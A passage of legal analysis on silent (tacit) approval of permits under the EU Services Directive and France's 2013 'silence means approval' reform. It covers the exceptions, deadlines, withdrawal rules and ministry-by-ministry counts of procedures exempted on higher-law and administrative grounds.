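The directive also excludes temporary work agencies, private security firms, notaries, bailiffs and activities connected with official authority. Parliament wanted to exclude legal services to the extent that other EU laws governed them. The Commission saw no need, because Article 3 already gives priority to a more specific EU law if it conflicts with the directive.

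A field's exclusion from the directive is weak evidence that anyone thought silent approval too risky for it, because the exclusions do not rank activities by danger. They cover healthcare, but also notaries and radio stations. Banks are excluded because they already had EU rules, and the Commission and Parliament disagreed over how widely to draw the exclusion for social services.

Where an exclusion applies, the directive neither requires nor forbids silent approval, so each state may choose. Recital 9 places land-use rules, town planning and building standards outside the directive if they apply to businesses in the same way as to private individuals. France could therefore continue to grant building permits by silence after 2006, but the directive was not the reason it did so.

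It can be hard to tell where an exclusion ends. In the case about holiday flats, the directive would not have applied if the French permit had been a town-planning rule. The Court held that the permit was not such a rule, because it targeted a particular service. So a government cannot avoid silent approval just by putting a business permit into its planning code.

Other EU laws can also displace parts of the directive. In the handbook, the European Commission gave the example of an EU waste directive that required permits for certain activities. States therefore did not have to justify those permits under Article 9. But the waste directive did not regulate how permits were processed, so the Commission considered that Articles 10 to 13 applied to the procedure. On its own, this view seems to make silence count as approval for waste permits, which the Court of Justice had ruled out in its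 2001 judgment against Belgium. A state could avoid the conflict by relying on Article 3, which gives priority to the more specific law, or by using the exception in Article 13(4).

### Exceptions for reasons of public interest

The directive covers most services, including estate agencies, building firms, car rental, tour guides and amusement parks. For these, a state may make exceptions to silent approval only where an overriding reason of public interest justifies it.

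Recital 40 lists more than twenty reasons that the Court of Justice has accepted, including public security, public health, consumer protection, animal welfare, road safety, fraud prevention, the environment and the national language. Article 16 allows fewer reasons when a business provides services only temporarily in another member state. The host state may then impose its own requirements only for public policy, public security, public health or the environment.

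The list in recital 40 does not include an overworked office. A state also cannot rely on purely economic aims, such as protecting existing firms from competition, because the Court of Justice does not accept them as grounds for restricting the right to set up a business. This presumably also limits which third parties count under Article 13(4). If someone applies to open a nightclub, the neighbours' interest in sleeping at night could justify an exception, but a competing nightclub owner's interest in keeping out a rival should not.

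Naming a reason from the list is not enough. In recital 56, the legislators wrote that states must always respect necessity and proportionality. A measure must serve the interest it is supposed to protect (necessity) and restrict businesses no more than it needs to (proportionality).

For the climbing hall, a government could cite public safety, but it would have to show that silent approval would put climbers at risk and that no milder measure would protect them. If officials need 90 days to check the anchors properly, a milder measure would be a 90-day review period, with silence still counting as approval at the end. The government could also let the hall open and inspect it in the first week. But a badly fixed anchor could kill someone on the first day, which is a decent argument for an exception. The government would struggle to justify an exception for tour guides, because it could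 still cancel an unqualified guide's permit before much harm was done.

The exception has to cover a kind of activity, not an individual applicant. Recital 63 allows different arrangements "in respect of certain activities", and when the authority acknowledges an application, it has to tell the applicant if silence will mean approval. An official who becomes uneasy about the climbing hall in June cannot then decide that silence will mean refusal for that application. The official can extend the period if the authority has not already done so, or refuse the permit and explain why. The Commission also takes the view that states should not apply the exception case by case.

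It is less clear how convincing a government's reasons have to be. The Commission's handbook restricts the exception to "specific cases", and its only example is activities with a potentially lasting impact on the environment. The word "lasting" suggests that the Commission considered whether the damage could be repaired as well as how bad it was. But the handbook is guidance, so the Court of Justice can disagree with it. The Commission announced in *Services Directive Handbook/Proportionality Test Directive Guidance* (2022) that it had replaced the handbook with an updated edition in December 2022, partly to include later judgments.

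The 2020 judgment on holiday flats concerned Article 9, so it does not settle the matter either, but an overriding reason means the same in both articles. If a housing shortage can justify requiring a permit, it could in principle also justify a rule that the permit does not arise from silence. The state would have to argue for that rule separately, because a permit can be necessary even if an occasional unexamined approval would be tolerable. A city could probably tolerate ten holiday flats approved without examination, but it is harder to say that of ten waste dumps.

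### Why silent refusal remains possible

A state that uses the exception still has to decide what silence will mean. One possibility, given in Recital 63, is that the application counts as rejected and the applicant can challenge the rejection in court.

Silent refusal still deals with some of the complaint in recital 43, much of which was about waits with no fixed end and officials who used their powers arbitrarily. It ends the wait on a fixed date and lets the applicant go to court. The woman with the climbing hall still could not open on 19 June, but she could ask a judge to examine what the authority had done.

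Silent refusal is harder to reconcile with the duty to give reasons. Article 10(6) requires an authority to give full reasons when it refuses a permit, and a silent authority gives none. The European Commission added to the difficulty by writing in its handbook that states which depart from silent approval must still guarantee fast procedures and ensure that decisions are "reasoned and open to challenge before the courts". Recital 63 mentions only the last of these conditions, that the refusal be open to challenge in court.

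One way to reconcile the texts would be to treat silence as a refusal, so that the applicant can go to court, but require the authority to give reasons if the applicant asks. The reasons would come late, but early enough for the applicant to use them. On a stricter reading, an authority that lets the deadline pass without giving reasons always breaches Article 10(6), and the silent refusal only gives the applicant a way to complain about the breach. On either reading, the authority still owes the applicant a proper answer after the deadline.

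Under Recital 63, the different arrangements "could include" silent refusal, so states may adopt others. They could, for example, send an unanswered file to a higher authority with its own short deadline. This would protect the public from an unexamined approval and spare the applicant a lawsuit, if the higher authority had staff available to read the file.

### What states had to do by the end of 2009

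National governments had until 28 December 2009 to transpose the directive. By then they had to find every permit required for a service the directive covered, including permits required by regional authorities, local councils and professional bodies, and decide whether to keep each one. Each permit they kept needed a review period and a rule about silence. To avoid gaps, the Commission advised governments to put the general principles into a single framework law or into their codes of administrative procedure.

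Article 9(2) also made states report which permits they were keeping and why these met the test. Parliament had tried to remove permits from this evaluation, but the Commission had refused, calling the evaluation essential. But neither Article 9 nor Article 13 required states to tell the Commission which permits they had exempted from silent approval, or why.

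## 2013: France makes two months of silence mean approval

### An amendment without an impact study

At a press conference on 16 May 2013, President François Hollande announced a "simplification shock" (*choc de simplification*) for the French administration. One of the planned changes was to reverse the general rule of 1900, so that an authority's silence would count as approval. A parliamentary report by Alain Lambert and Jean-Claude Boulard had recommended this earlier that year, as Deguergue recounts.

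The government added the reversal by amendment to a bill, already before Parliament, that would authorise ministers to simplify dealings between citizens and the administration. Amendments do not go through the Conseil d'État, which usually advises on government bills. Critics also complained that there had been no impact study. Such a study could have estimated how many requests each office left unanswered for more than two months, and so how many approvals the new rule would produce if offices kept working as before.

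The Senate adopted the bill on 16 July under an accelerated procedure, and the National Assembly adopted its own version on 16 September (JORF, *Loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, 2013). Between the two votes, on 13 August, the prime minister asked the Conseil d'État to study how to apply the new rule. Deguergue thinks the request looked like a call for help. The Conseil d'État adopted its study on 30 January 2014, eleven weeks after Hollande signed the law.

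Nobody referred the law to the Constitutional Council, so the Council did not examine it before it took effect. Monot-Fouletier points out that parliament could present the reform as feasible, even ordinary, because silence already meant approval in several hundred procedures. She also asks whether it would have been simpler, though less symbolic, to add to those procedures.

### The link to the Services Directive

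France had been due to transpose the Services Directive by the end of 2009. According to the French answers to ACA-Europe, the law of 2013 was not as such meant to transpose Article 13(4), the directive's rule on silence, although the articles that now contain the French rule do transpose it.

Deguergue and Monot-Fouletier both still see the directive's influence on the reform. Deguergue also mentions Italy, which made silent approval its general principle in 2005, except in fields such as the environment, immigration and public health.

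The French rule is broader than the directive because it covers more than permits for services. It applies to requests from private individuals as well as businesses, and to fields the directive leaves out. EU law did not require France to change how it handled those requests.

### The two-month rule and its five exclusions

Under the 2013 law, if the administration does not answer a request within two months, its silence counts as a decision to accept. The law introduced this rule by rewriting Article 21 of the law of 12 April 2000, and the rule is now in Article L. 231-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration. It took effect on 12 November 2014 for the state and its administrative bodies, and a year later for local authorities, social security bodies and others that run administrative public services. Monot-Fouletier takes the delay as a sign that parliament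 knew the law would be hard to apply.

Article L. 231-4 lists five situations in which two months of silence still mean refusal:

- **The request does not seek an individual decision.** A resident who asks the mayor to change the parking rules for a whole street is asking for a general rule.
- **No statute or regulation provides a procedure for the request, or it is a complaint or an administrative appeal.** Otherwise people could invent a request and acquire a right to whatever they had asked for.
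- **The request is financial.** This protects public money, and it covers claims for compensation. The government can make exceptions by decree for social security.
- **Silent approval would conflict with higher law.** The grounds are France's international and European commitments, national security, liberties and constitutional principles, and public order. They partly repeat the limits of the law of 2000, which drew on the Constitutional Council's decision about security cameras.
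- **The request comes from one of the authority's own staff.** A civil servant who asks for a transfer cannot obtain it through silence.

Four of these exclusions apply without further legislation, but the higher-law exception applies only in cases that the government specifies by decree, after consulting the Conseil d'État. If an official forgets to list a dangerous activity and no other exclusion covers it, silence now counts as approval, which exposes the public to the danger. Before 2014, silence would have meant refusal, so the same oversight would only have inconvenienced applicants.

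### Administrative exceptions and different deadlines

Under Article L. 231-5, the government may also exempt decisions because of their subject or for reasons of "good administration". The 2013 law required these exemptions to be made by a decree that had gone before both the Conseil d'État and the Council of Ministers, the cabinet meeting chaired by the president. Monot-Fouletier regards the power as discretionary, since the government can decide when good administration requires silence to count as refusal.

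Good administration can also be an argument for either rule. Deguergue notes that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to it, which might seem to favour a prompt answer, yet French law also uses it to justify exemptions from silent approval. For service permits, the directive allows an exception only for an overriding reason of public interest, and its list of reasons does not include an office's convenience. France would presumably have to show that exempting such a permit also served a purpose like safety or consumer protection.

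Article L. 231-6 lets the government change the review period by decree if a procedure is urgent or complex. Judges can check whether the procedure meets that condition. The French answers to ACA-Europe list periods of six months for a foreign resident's request to bring family members to France and 90 days for a volunteer's visa. Monot-Fouletier cites one month for hunting permits, after which silence means refusal.

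If an office needs five months to examine a file properly, a five-month period gives it enough time, but silence still counts as approval at the end. An exemption protects the public even if the office never examines the file, because silence then does not count as approval. The law does not require the government to try a longer period before it grants an exemption for good administration.

Some requests fall outside both rules. According to Monot-Fouletier, silence on an asylum application produces no decision, while requests to industrial or commercial public services remained under the law of 1900 and so counted as refused after four months of silence.

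To help applicants, parliament required the prime minister's services to publish a list of the procedures in which silence means approval. Lawyers found this odd, because legislators normally list the exceptions to a principle and let the principle cover everything else. The list appeared in November 2014 with a warning that it had no legal force of its own, and the jurist Paul Cassia called the result a "complexity shock". Applicants could not rely on the list in court if it turned out to be wrong, or be sure that silence meant refusal if their procedure was missing from it.

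### From the application to the certificate

If an application reaches the wrong office, that office must forward it to the right one and tell the applicant. Under the *Code des relations entre le public et l'administration* (Legifrance), the two-month period for silent approval starts when the right office receives the application. Monot-Fouletier explains that the administration needs more time when its silence will create rights.

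If documents are missing, the office must list them and set a date for the applicant to send them. The two months then start only when the office has received them all. If the office does not request them, the period runs from the day it received the application, and the applicant can obtain approval on an incomplete file.

The code sets no deadline for an office to request missing documents. Deguergue warns that an office can wait until just before silence would become approval, ask for a document and so gain another two months. A newer article, L. 114-5-1, helps a little by forbidding an office to stop examining an application for a right just because a document is missing, unless it cannot examine the application properly without that document. But the article does not make the two-month period start any earlier.

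The office must also acknowledge the application, within ten working days if it was submitted electronically. The acknowledgement must state the date of receipt, the contact details of the department in charge, the date on which silence will take effect and whether silence will mean approval or refusal. In an answer to parliament published by the Assemblée nationale, the government argued that these acknowledgements and the online lists allowed citizens to understand the reform.

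An office that neglects an application may also fail to acknowledge receiving it. According to Deguergue, the Conseil d'État's study concluded that approval arises even if no acknowledgement was sent. But if the administration disputes the filing date, the applicant has to prove it.

The opposite dispute can also arise, when the office insists that it refused in time but the applicant never received the letter. In *Question écrite n° 49057*, the deputy Lionel Tardy (2014) asked the government in February 2014 what it would do about such cases. The government published its reply thirteen months later and said only that the rules on proof had not changed.

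An applicant doesn't need confirmation of a silent approval, but a bank or an insurer may want written proof. Article L. 232-3 therefore entitles the applicant to a certificate on request, at any time. The certificate records that the approval exists, but it doesn't mean that anyone has examined the application.

### Neighbours and other third parties

Third parties can challenge a silent approval in court under the same conditions as a written one, but they first have to find out about it. Article L. 232-2 therefore requires the administration to publish the application, with the date on which it will count as accepted. Publishing the application rather than the decision means that a neighbour who sees the notice in time can object while the administration can still refuse.

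The duty applies only if the administration would have had to publish a written approval. A government circular of November 2014 described the duty more broadly, as covering applications whose silent approval could affect third parties (summarised by the legal department of the Paris public hospitals in AP-HP's *Circulaire du 13 novembre 2014*, 2014). A circular cannot widen the law, so a neighbour would do better to rely on the law's narrower wording.

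Deguergue doubts that the notice protects third parties much. The administration may publish it online, and she expects them to have to search official websites for a long time. By the time they find it, the two-month deadline for going to court may often have passed. She suspects that parliament accepted this because it wanted fewer lawsuits over silence. A silent refusal gives the applicant a reason to sue, but only third parties have a reason to challenge a silent approval, and many of them won't know about it.

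Those who do sue over a silent approval have no stated reasons to challenge, whereas an applicant who receives a silent refusal can ask the authority to explain it, if the decision is of a kind that requires reasons. Monot-Fouletier thinks the reformers should have required the administration to explain every silent decision afterwards, including approvals. An office that had not opened the file would probably have no reasons to give, but having to admit that it had not opened it would at least help a judge.

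### Withdrawal within four months

Under Article L. 242-1, an authority may withdraw a decision that created rights only if the decision was unlawful, and only within four months of making it. It can do so on its own initiative or at a third party's request. In 2015, Deguergue still described a two-month limit for silent approvals, so the administration now has twice as long to discover a mistake.

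Under a separate rule, if an approval depends on a continuing condition and the holder stops meeting it, the authority can end the approval at any time. This covers a business that lets its compulsory insurance lapse, for example. The rule is less help if the business should never have received a permit, because the flaw was there from the start and the four-month limit applies.

The authority also cannot withdraw a lawful approval merely because it has changed its mind. Monot-Fouletier finds silent approval even more worrying because of this rule. For many permits, the authority may lawfully say either yes or no. If it would have refused a project as unwise, though not illegal, it permanently loses that option when the deadline passes. Where the law gives the authority no choice, silence may grant a permit that the applicant was due anyway. The public therefore loses more from silent approval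 when a decision requires more judgment.

### A riding school, 3 February to 24 August

In this example, a farmer needs a permit to open a riding school, and the ordinary two-month rule applies. On 3 February he applies online to the town hall, which is the wrong office. The town hall forwards the application to the prefecture, the state's local office, which receives it on 10 February. The same day, the prefecture tells him that a safety plan is missing and gives him a month to send it.

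He sends the plan on 24 February, which completes the file and starts the two months. On 24 April the prefecture still hasn't answered, so he has his permit, more than eleven weeks after he first applied. If the permit is unlawful, the prefecture can withdraw it until 24 August.

Suppose that in June an inspector finds that the stables are too close to a public well, which breaks a health rule. The prefecture can withdraw the permit because it was unlawful from the start. If the inspector finds this in September, the prefecture can no longer withdraw the permit, though it may have other powers, such as ordering the stables to be moved. If the inspector only thinks the lane is too narrow for so many visitors, and no rule forbids it, the prefecture can't withdraw the permit even in June.

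If the government had exempted this permit from silent approval, both the dates and the result would be different:

| | Silence means approval | The permit is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the two months | 24 February, when the prefecture has every document | 3 February, when the town hall receives the application |
| Effect of the missing plan | The period has not started | The period pauses from 10 to 24 February |
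| End of the period | 24 April | 17 April |
| Result | The farmer may open | The farmer may not open, but has two months to sue |
| What the prefecture can do next | Withdraw the permit until 24 August, if it is unlawful | Confirm the refusal in writing, or grant the permit after all |

The farmer's silent refusal comes a week before his silent approval would have, because the refusal period is already running while his application is at the wrong office. If the administration never sent him a proper acknowledgement, it cannot hold him to the two-month limit for going to court. But the Conseil d'État has ruled that someone who demonstrably knew of a silent refusal must still go to court within a limited time, generally one year.

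The prefecture could have delayed the silent approval much further. If it had not asked for the safety plan, the two months would have run from 10 February to 10 April. If it had asked for the plan on 9 April and the applicant had sent it the next day, he would have had to wait until 10 June.

### Fear of approving by accident

The government defended the reform as a way to make offices respond to requests. According to the French answers to ACA-Europe, it wanted the risk of unlawful silent approvals to bring about a profound change in administrative culture.

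Deguergue, though critical of the reform, accepts part of this argument. Officials now have to look at each file at least long enough to check that it has reached the right office and that nothing is missing. Once they have opened the file, they are more likely to answer it, although that first check can be very brief.

The government also expected departments to handle requests more efficiently. In July 2013 a committee of ministers on modernising the administration predicted gains from putting procedures online, and the 2014 circular instructed every department to review how it handled requests. The Conseil d'État foresaw new computer systems for tracking deadlines. These can warn officials of an approaching deadline, but someone still has to assess each request. Deguergue cites another jurist, Hélène Pauliat, who warned that the quality of decisions might fall if resources did not grow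 with the workload.

It is also unclear how much the threat of automatic approval worries individual officials. According to the answers to ACA-Europe, missing a deadline does not normally lead to disciplinary action in France, because the law supplies a decision anyway. A bad permit approved this way may bring the office some embarrassment and a lawsuit, but the people near the riding school are the ones in danger.

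Monot-Fouletier objects, much as de Graaf and Hoogstra do, that when silence means yes, the applicant's private interest prevails over the general interest without anyone having compared the two. This objection would apply even if most offices did answer faster. She concedes that nearly all the exceptions are based on some consideration of general interest, but finds it unsatisfactory that the main rule puts that interest second.

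The government could defend only some of the exceptions by saying that silent approval was never meant for cases in which much was at stake. According to the French answers to ACA-Europe, exceptions also exist where the administration could hardly meet the deadline and silence would produce unlawful approvals. The reform was supposed to pressure slow offices into answering, but Article L. 231-5 allowed the government to exempt them because they were slow.

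## 2014 and 2015: which French procedures were exempted, and on what grounds

### Sorting the procedures

The Conseil d'État's study of 30 January 2014 explained the scope of each exception to the new rule that silence means approval, so that ministries would depart from it only within strict limits. Ministries then had until November 2014 to review every request that a citizen or company could make of them and decide what silence would mean for each.

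According to Portelli and Sueur, the Conseil d'État had also proposed applying silent approval by subject area, presumably with one rule for each. The government decided procedure by procedure instead. The senators illustrate the result with requests a family might make. Silence means approval after two months if a child wants to change schools in the middle of a course, and after three months if the family wants a school outside the catchment area. It means refusal after two months for an application to the preparatory classes for France's elite colleges, and after eight months for a request for a room in university housing.

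According to the Ministère des affaires sociales et de la santé's *Note de présentation*, the ministry's legal department found 320 procedures, 273 of them in health and the rest in social services and social security. It set aside those that only a public body can start, those for which a statute already prescribed silent refusal, and 13 that the 2013 law excluded automatically, mainly because they concerned money. It then listed 54 higher-law exceptions and 88 administrative exceptions. Silent approval applied to the remaining 144 procedures.

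The Ministère des affaires sociales, de la santé et des droits des femmes put its drafts online from 2 to 16 September 2014. The page had 1,141 visits and six people commented, according to the ministry's *Synthèse des observations du public sur la consultation ouverte*. Some feared that an authority short of time or staff would end up approving applications it had not examined, and that ambulance operators might start work without meeting the legal conditions. A union of public health pharmacist-inspectors had the same fear about biomedical research sites, because of the risk to volunteers. In its summary, the ministry replied to the comments about deadlines but not to these fears.

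The Conseil d'État reviewed 43 draft decrees, which named 1,843 procedures for which silence would still mean refusal. The government published 42 decrees on 1 November 2014, eleven days before the new rule took effect. AP-HP's *Décrets d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013* (2014) lists them by ministry. Twenty-eight contain exceptions, another 13 change the period after which silence means approval, and one lets the government adapt older regulations. The government published no single list of exempt procedures, so anyone checking whether a procedure was exempt had to find the right decree.

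### Twice as many refusals as approvals

The senators counted about 3,600 state procedures as of July 2015. Silence meant approval in 1,200 of them and refusal, the exception to the rule, in the other 2,400. Only 730 procedures, about one in five, worked as the president had announced, with silence meaning approval after two months. In the remaining 470, approval came after a longer period of up to a year.

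Silent approvals had tripled from the 400 or so that existed before the reform, although the senators wrote that the number had quadrupled.

The 2,400 refusals were divided into 1,800 higher-law exceptions and 600 administrative exceptions. The first figure is probably too high, judging by the ministries' own counts.

In November 2014 the deputy Lionel Tardy asked the ministers individually how they had sorted their procedures. Agriculture replied in January 2015 (*Question écrite n° 69497*), ecology in July 2015 (*Question écrite n° 69489*) and justice not until November 2016 (*Question écrite n° 69491*). The ministers for health, the interior and labour never answered (*Questions écrites n° 69494, n° 69496 and n° 69495*), and those questions lapsed when the parliament ended in June 2017. The health figures below come from the health ministry's drafts of September 2014, and the others from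 the answers to Tardy.

| Department | Silent approvals | Higher-law exceptions | Administrative exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 194 | 233 | 40 |
| Health and social affairs (draft) | 144 | 54 | 88 |
| Agriculture | 144 | 28 | 38 |
| Justice | 105 | 36 | 118 |
| Education and research | about 165 | 4 | 31 |
| Economy | 49 | 20 | 24 |
| Defence | 43 | 48 | 18 |
| Housing | 40 | 4 | 39 |
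| Prime minister's services | 1 | 19 | 2 |

These nine departments account for roughly three-quarters of the silent approvals that the senators counted and two-thirds of the administrative exceptions. But they had only 446 higher-law exceptions, a quarter of the 1,800. For the total to reach 1,800, the rest of the government, including the interior, labour and foreign ministries, would have needed about 1,350 more, nearly six times as many as the ecology ministry had.

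A more likely explanation is that the 1,800 include requests that the law excludes without any decree. Portelli told the Senate's law committee that these exceptions came from the law itself. In its answer to Tardy's *Question écrite n° 69493*, the defence ministry counted 92 procedures in which silence meant refusal. Of these, 26 were requests about money or from its own staff, which the statute excludes automatically. If other ministries sent the senators similar figures, the total would include many procedures whose exemption did not rest on a higher law.

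The procedures counted also differ widely in how many applications they cover. The housing ministry explained in its answer to Tardy's *Question écrite n° 69499* that it had counted all planning permissions as one decision to keep its list readable. Building permits, which people apply for every day across France, therefore fall within a single entry, and a permit that one company might request once in ten years also counts as one entry. The totals show how ministries classified their procedures, but not what share of applications the exceptions cover.

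The rule applied to local authorities and social security bodies a year later than to the state. By July 2015, the government had identified about 690 procedures for these bodies, 275 of them local and 415 in social security. More decrees followed that November, including exceptions based on higher law for the bodies that govern the health professions, according to AP-HP's *Décret n° 2015-1450 du 10 novembre 2015* (2015).

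### Why ecology and justice differ

The ecology ministry had almost six higher-law exceptions for every administrative one, while the justice ministry had more than three administrative exceptions for every higher-law one. The ministries' circumstances suggest that the difference has some explanation other than ecology protecting the public and justice protecting its offices from work.

Many of the ecology ministry's permits exist because of EU directives. After the Court of Justice's 2001 judgment against Belgium, a state could hardly treat silence as approval of a project that a directive requires it to examine. The ministry's draft cites the directives on environmental assessment beside the relevant entries. The ministry therefore had a reason based in higher law to exempt a large part of its work. For about 50 other decisions, older rules already treated silence as refusal, and the ministry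 left those rules in place without adding them to either list.

The justice ministry attributed its figures to the nature of the procedures, many of which concern regulated professions, to the people involved, such as prisoners, and to the effect of some decisions on how courts' sentences are carried out. The senators mention the isolation of adult prisoners among the administrative exceptions, where an unexamined approval could put someone in danger. The ministry evidently did not think that silent approval would conflict with the constitution or a treaty in this case, so it used the administrative ground, which required no such conflict.

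The agriculture ministry is in between, with 28 higher-law and 38 administrative exceptions. It kept another 32 procedures under silent refusal because a special statute or a directly applicable EU regulation already governed them. Neither of its decrees on exceptions lists these 32, although a conflict with an EU regulation is similar to the conflict with European commitments that other ministries cited.

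How an exception is labelled depends a good deal on the source of the permit. A permit that implements an EU directive is likely to be labelled a higher-law exception, while one that exists only in French law is more likely to be labelled an administrative exception, even if a mistake would be just as serious. In the draft of its second decree, the health ministry cited both the stakes of the decision and good administration to justify its administrative exceptions.

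Some procedures were exempted because places were scarce, rather than because of danger or slow officials. The education ministry, answering Tardy's *Question écrite n° 69490*, reported that about 82 per cent of its roughly 200 procedures were now under silent approval. It exempted, among others, admission to selective courses and rooms in student residences, because there are far more applicants than places. If a housing office with 100 rooms failed to answer 500 students, silent approval would give all of them a right to a room. A longer deadline would not help, because the office has to compare the applicants before it can accept any of them.

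### Pathogens, plutonium and explosives

The higher-law lists contain the activities one would expect. In the next table, the first four entries come from the Ministère des affaires sociales et de la santé's *Exceptions à l'application du principe « silence vaut accord »*, the consultation draft of its higher-law decree. The two on nuclear material come from the equivalent draft, the Ministère de l'écologie's *Exceptions à l'application du principe « silence vaut accord »*. The permit to own a weapon, an interior ministry matter, is one of the senators' examples. The last three come from the published defence decree, the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Décret n° 2014-1285* (2014).

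| Permit to | Legal basis | Ground | Silence means refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce, transport, keep or use listed micro-organisms and toxins | Public health code, L. 5139-2 | Health, bodily integrity or public order | 90 days |
| Put a medicine for humans on the market | Public health code, L. 5121-8 | Health, bodily integrity or public order | 210 days |
| Produce, trade in or use narcotics | Public health code, R. 5132-74 | Health, bodily integrity or public order | Two months |
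| Use water for human consumption | Public health code, L. 1321-7 | Health, bodily integrity or public order | Four months, or six if the national food and environmental safety agency must give an opinion |
| Import, keep or use nuclear material outside the nuclear deterrent | Defence code, R. 1333-3 to R. 1333-10 | Higher law in general | Six months, or three for transport |
| Move plutonium, or uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | Defence code, R. 1333-11 | Higher law in general | Three months |
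| Acquire and keep a weapon | Internal security code, L. 312-2 | Public order | Two months |
| Produce explosives for civilian use | Defence code, R. 2352-24 | Higher law in general | Two months |
| Manufacture or trade in weapons of categories A and B | Decree 2013-700 | Higher law in general | Two months |
| Operate a hazardous industrial site run by the defence ministry or forming part of secret military infrastructure | Environment code, R. 512-26 and R. 517-1 | Higher law in general | Three months |

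The education ministry's only four exceptions based on higher law are of the same kind, covering the contained use of genetically modified organisms and space operations launched from French territory.

The grounds in the table are broad because the decrees don't give a separate reason for each entry. Ministries listed their procedures under a single formula that covers international commitments, national security, liberties and public order. The health ministry's explanatory note narrows this a little by citing the constitutional protection of health, respect for the human body and public order. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed toxin can therefore find out that silence means refusal, and after how long, but has to guess which principle approval by silence would violate. A judge hearing a challenge to the exception would also have to guess, or ask the ministry.

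The periods also don't get longer as the danger increases. Silence counts as refusal after two months for a manufacturer of explosives, while a company that wants to register a homeopathic remedy for animals waits 210 days. A doctor with a foreign diploma may wait a year. The ecology ministry's draft allows 18 months for laboratories that analyse water under the environment code.

These differences make more sense if the periods reflect how long each procedure takes. The drinking-water permit gets two extra months when a national agency has to be consulted, which adds a step but does not make the water more dangerous. A long period before silence counts as refusal also delays when the applicant can sue, so an authority that wants to avoid lawsuits has some reason to ask for a long period.

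The rules on nuclear transport show how an authority can be both careful and fairly quick. A company needs a permit to hold or use nuclear material, and the authority has six months to decide on it. Vehicles that carry the more sensitive categories need a separate approval, also with a six-month limit. Each journey then needs a further agreement, with a limit of 15 days for an ordinary domestic transport, one month if the material is coming from or going abroad, and three months if part of the route is by sea or air. If officials don't answer in time, the journey can't go ahead. They can presumably decide on a single journey in 15 days because the company and the vehicle have already been through months of review.

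For most of the nuclear permits, the ecology ministry's draft also starts the period only when the authority has a complete file with all the supporting evidence. This is unusual, because the period for silent refusal normally runs from the day any office receives the request. Comments on the Ministère de l'écologie's drafts objected that nobody could be sure when a file was complete, and proposed starting the period when the authority received the request or the last document. The uncertainty is less serious than under silent approval, because a dispute about completeness affects when the company can sue but cannot lead to plutonium being moved without permission.

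### First approvals and renewals

Because ministries decided procedure by procedure, they could treat a first permit differently from its renewal. A single rule for each subject area would have made this harder.

The senators give the example of scrapping cars. A company needs approval to store, clean up or shred end-of-life vehicles. If the authority does not answer a first application within 18 months, the application is refused. If it does not answer a renewal application, the renewal is granted, though only after more than two months. Article R. 543-162 of the environment code covers both kinds of application.

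Medicines follow the same pattern. In the health ministry's draft, 210 days of silence on a first application to market a medicine, including a generic, means refusal. But the senators list the renewal of a marketing authorisation among the procedures in which silence means approval after a period other than two months. The ministry also planned to treat silence as renewal of authorisations for ancillary therapeutic products, which come into contact with donated organs, tissues or cells before doctors use them.

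Another entry in the health draft helps explain the difference. If a company applies to make a type II change (the more significant kind) to an authorised medicine, 90 days of silence means refusal. The authority has examined the original product but not the changed one. An unchanged medicine up for renewal has already been fully examined, and patients have been taking it for years.

Silent refusal would also do more harm at renewal than at a first application. When an authority fails to answer a first application, patients continue without a medicine they never had. If silence ended an existing authorisation, pharmacies would lose the medicine because the authority had not processed a file, and patients who depended on it would have to change treatment. A scrapyard that lost its authorisation this way would have to close and dismiss its workers. The earlier argument that silent refusal leaves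 third parties unharmed therefore does not hold for renewals.

One purpose of a renewal is to make the authority review what has happened since the first decision, and silent approval lets it skip that review. An operator may have become careless, or side effects may have appeared that the original trials were too small to detect. Renewal by silence is safe only if the authority would learn of such problems in some other way, such as inspections or reports from doctors, and can act on them without waiting for the next renewal.

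The Ministère des affaires sociales et de la santé's *Tableau récapitulatif des décisions prises sur demande* gives a more complicated version of the rule for care homes and similar establishments. Six months of silence on an application to open one meant refusal. The applicant could then ask for the reasons, and if the authority did not supply them within a month, the permit was granted. Six months of silence on a renewal meant approval straight away. The rule for new homes put pressure on the authority to respond, but a home could still open unexamined if the authority missed both deadlines.

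Not every ministry let silence count as approval for renewals. In the ecology ministry's draft, silence on a request to renew a water permit means refusal after three months. Under the defence decree, silence means refusal for both the first issue and the renewal of test-flight crew licences. Neither text gives a reason, but a river may have changed since the first permit, and a test pilot's fitness can change too.

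The plan for tap water reversed this pattern. A supplier whose water exceeds a quality limit can ask the prefect for a temporary derogation, then a second and, in exceptional cases, a third. Silence used to mean refusal each time. The health ministry planned to make silence count as approval after more than two months for the first two requests, and to keep silent refusal after eight months for the third. An earlier approval is a sign that a scrapyard operator has passed an examination, whereas a supplier asking for a third derogation has already failed to fix the water during the first two.

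### Danger and convenience

The lists follow danger fairly well for activities that could kill many people at once. Pathogens, nuclear material, explosives and weapons all appear as higher-law exceptions. But many other higher-law exceptions have little to do with danger. Fifteen of the 54 entries in the health draft are about who may practise as a doctor, dentist, midwife or pharmacist, mostly people with foreign qualifications. Those entries do concern safety, but the draft also includes a bar in a protected zone and the homeopathic remedies. Ecology's draft includes requests for free greenhouse-gas allowances. The defence decree covers rehearsal flights for the Paris air show, the transfer of the body of a victim of the Second World War, and access to the laboratories of the École polytechnique, an engineering school under the defence ministry.

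Some of these entries may rest on a treaty or an EU law rather than on a risk, which the formula in the decrees allows. At least one seems to have had a more practical origin. The professional body for pharmacists asked the health ministry to keep the rule that silence means refusal for companies that deliver medical gases to patients' homes. An unqualified oxygen supplier could well endanger a patient, but the body's recorded argument was that it had to be consulted and needed a written document to update a shared register. The ministry agreed and placed the rule under the higher-law exception.

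The administrative lists also contain some serious matters, so the higher-law exceptions alone are an incomplete guide to what France considered risky. The education ministry used the administrative ground for requests to open or run certain private schools, because of the state's duty to guarantee every child's right to education. In August 2014 the health ministry consulted the nuclear safety authority (Autorité de sûreté nucléaire) about its draft list of administrative exceptions, which included permits to advertise the use of radionuclides. The authority's *Avis 2014-AV-0209 du 9 septembre 2014* (2014) treated this as a matter of nuclear safety.

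Not everything under silent approval is harmless. Owners who have to remove or seal asbestos must normally finish the work within 36 months, but for certain kinds of building they can ask the prefect for more time. Silence on such a request had meant refusal after four months. The health ministry planned to make it mean approval after six, so people could go on using a building with damaged asbestos because the prefect had not replied. It planned the same change for exceptional permission to draw drinking water from rivers or lakes that do not meet the standards.

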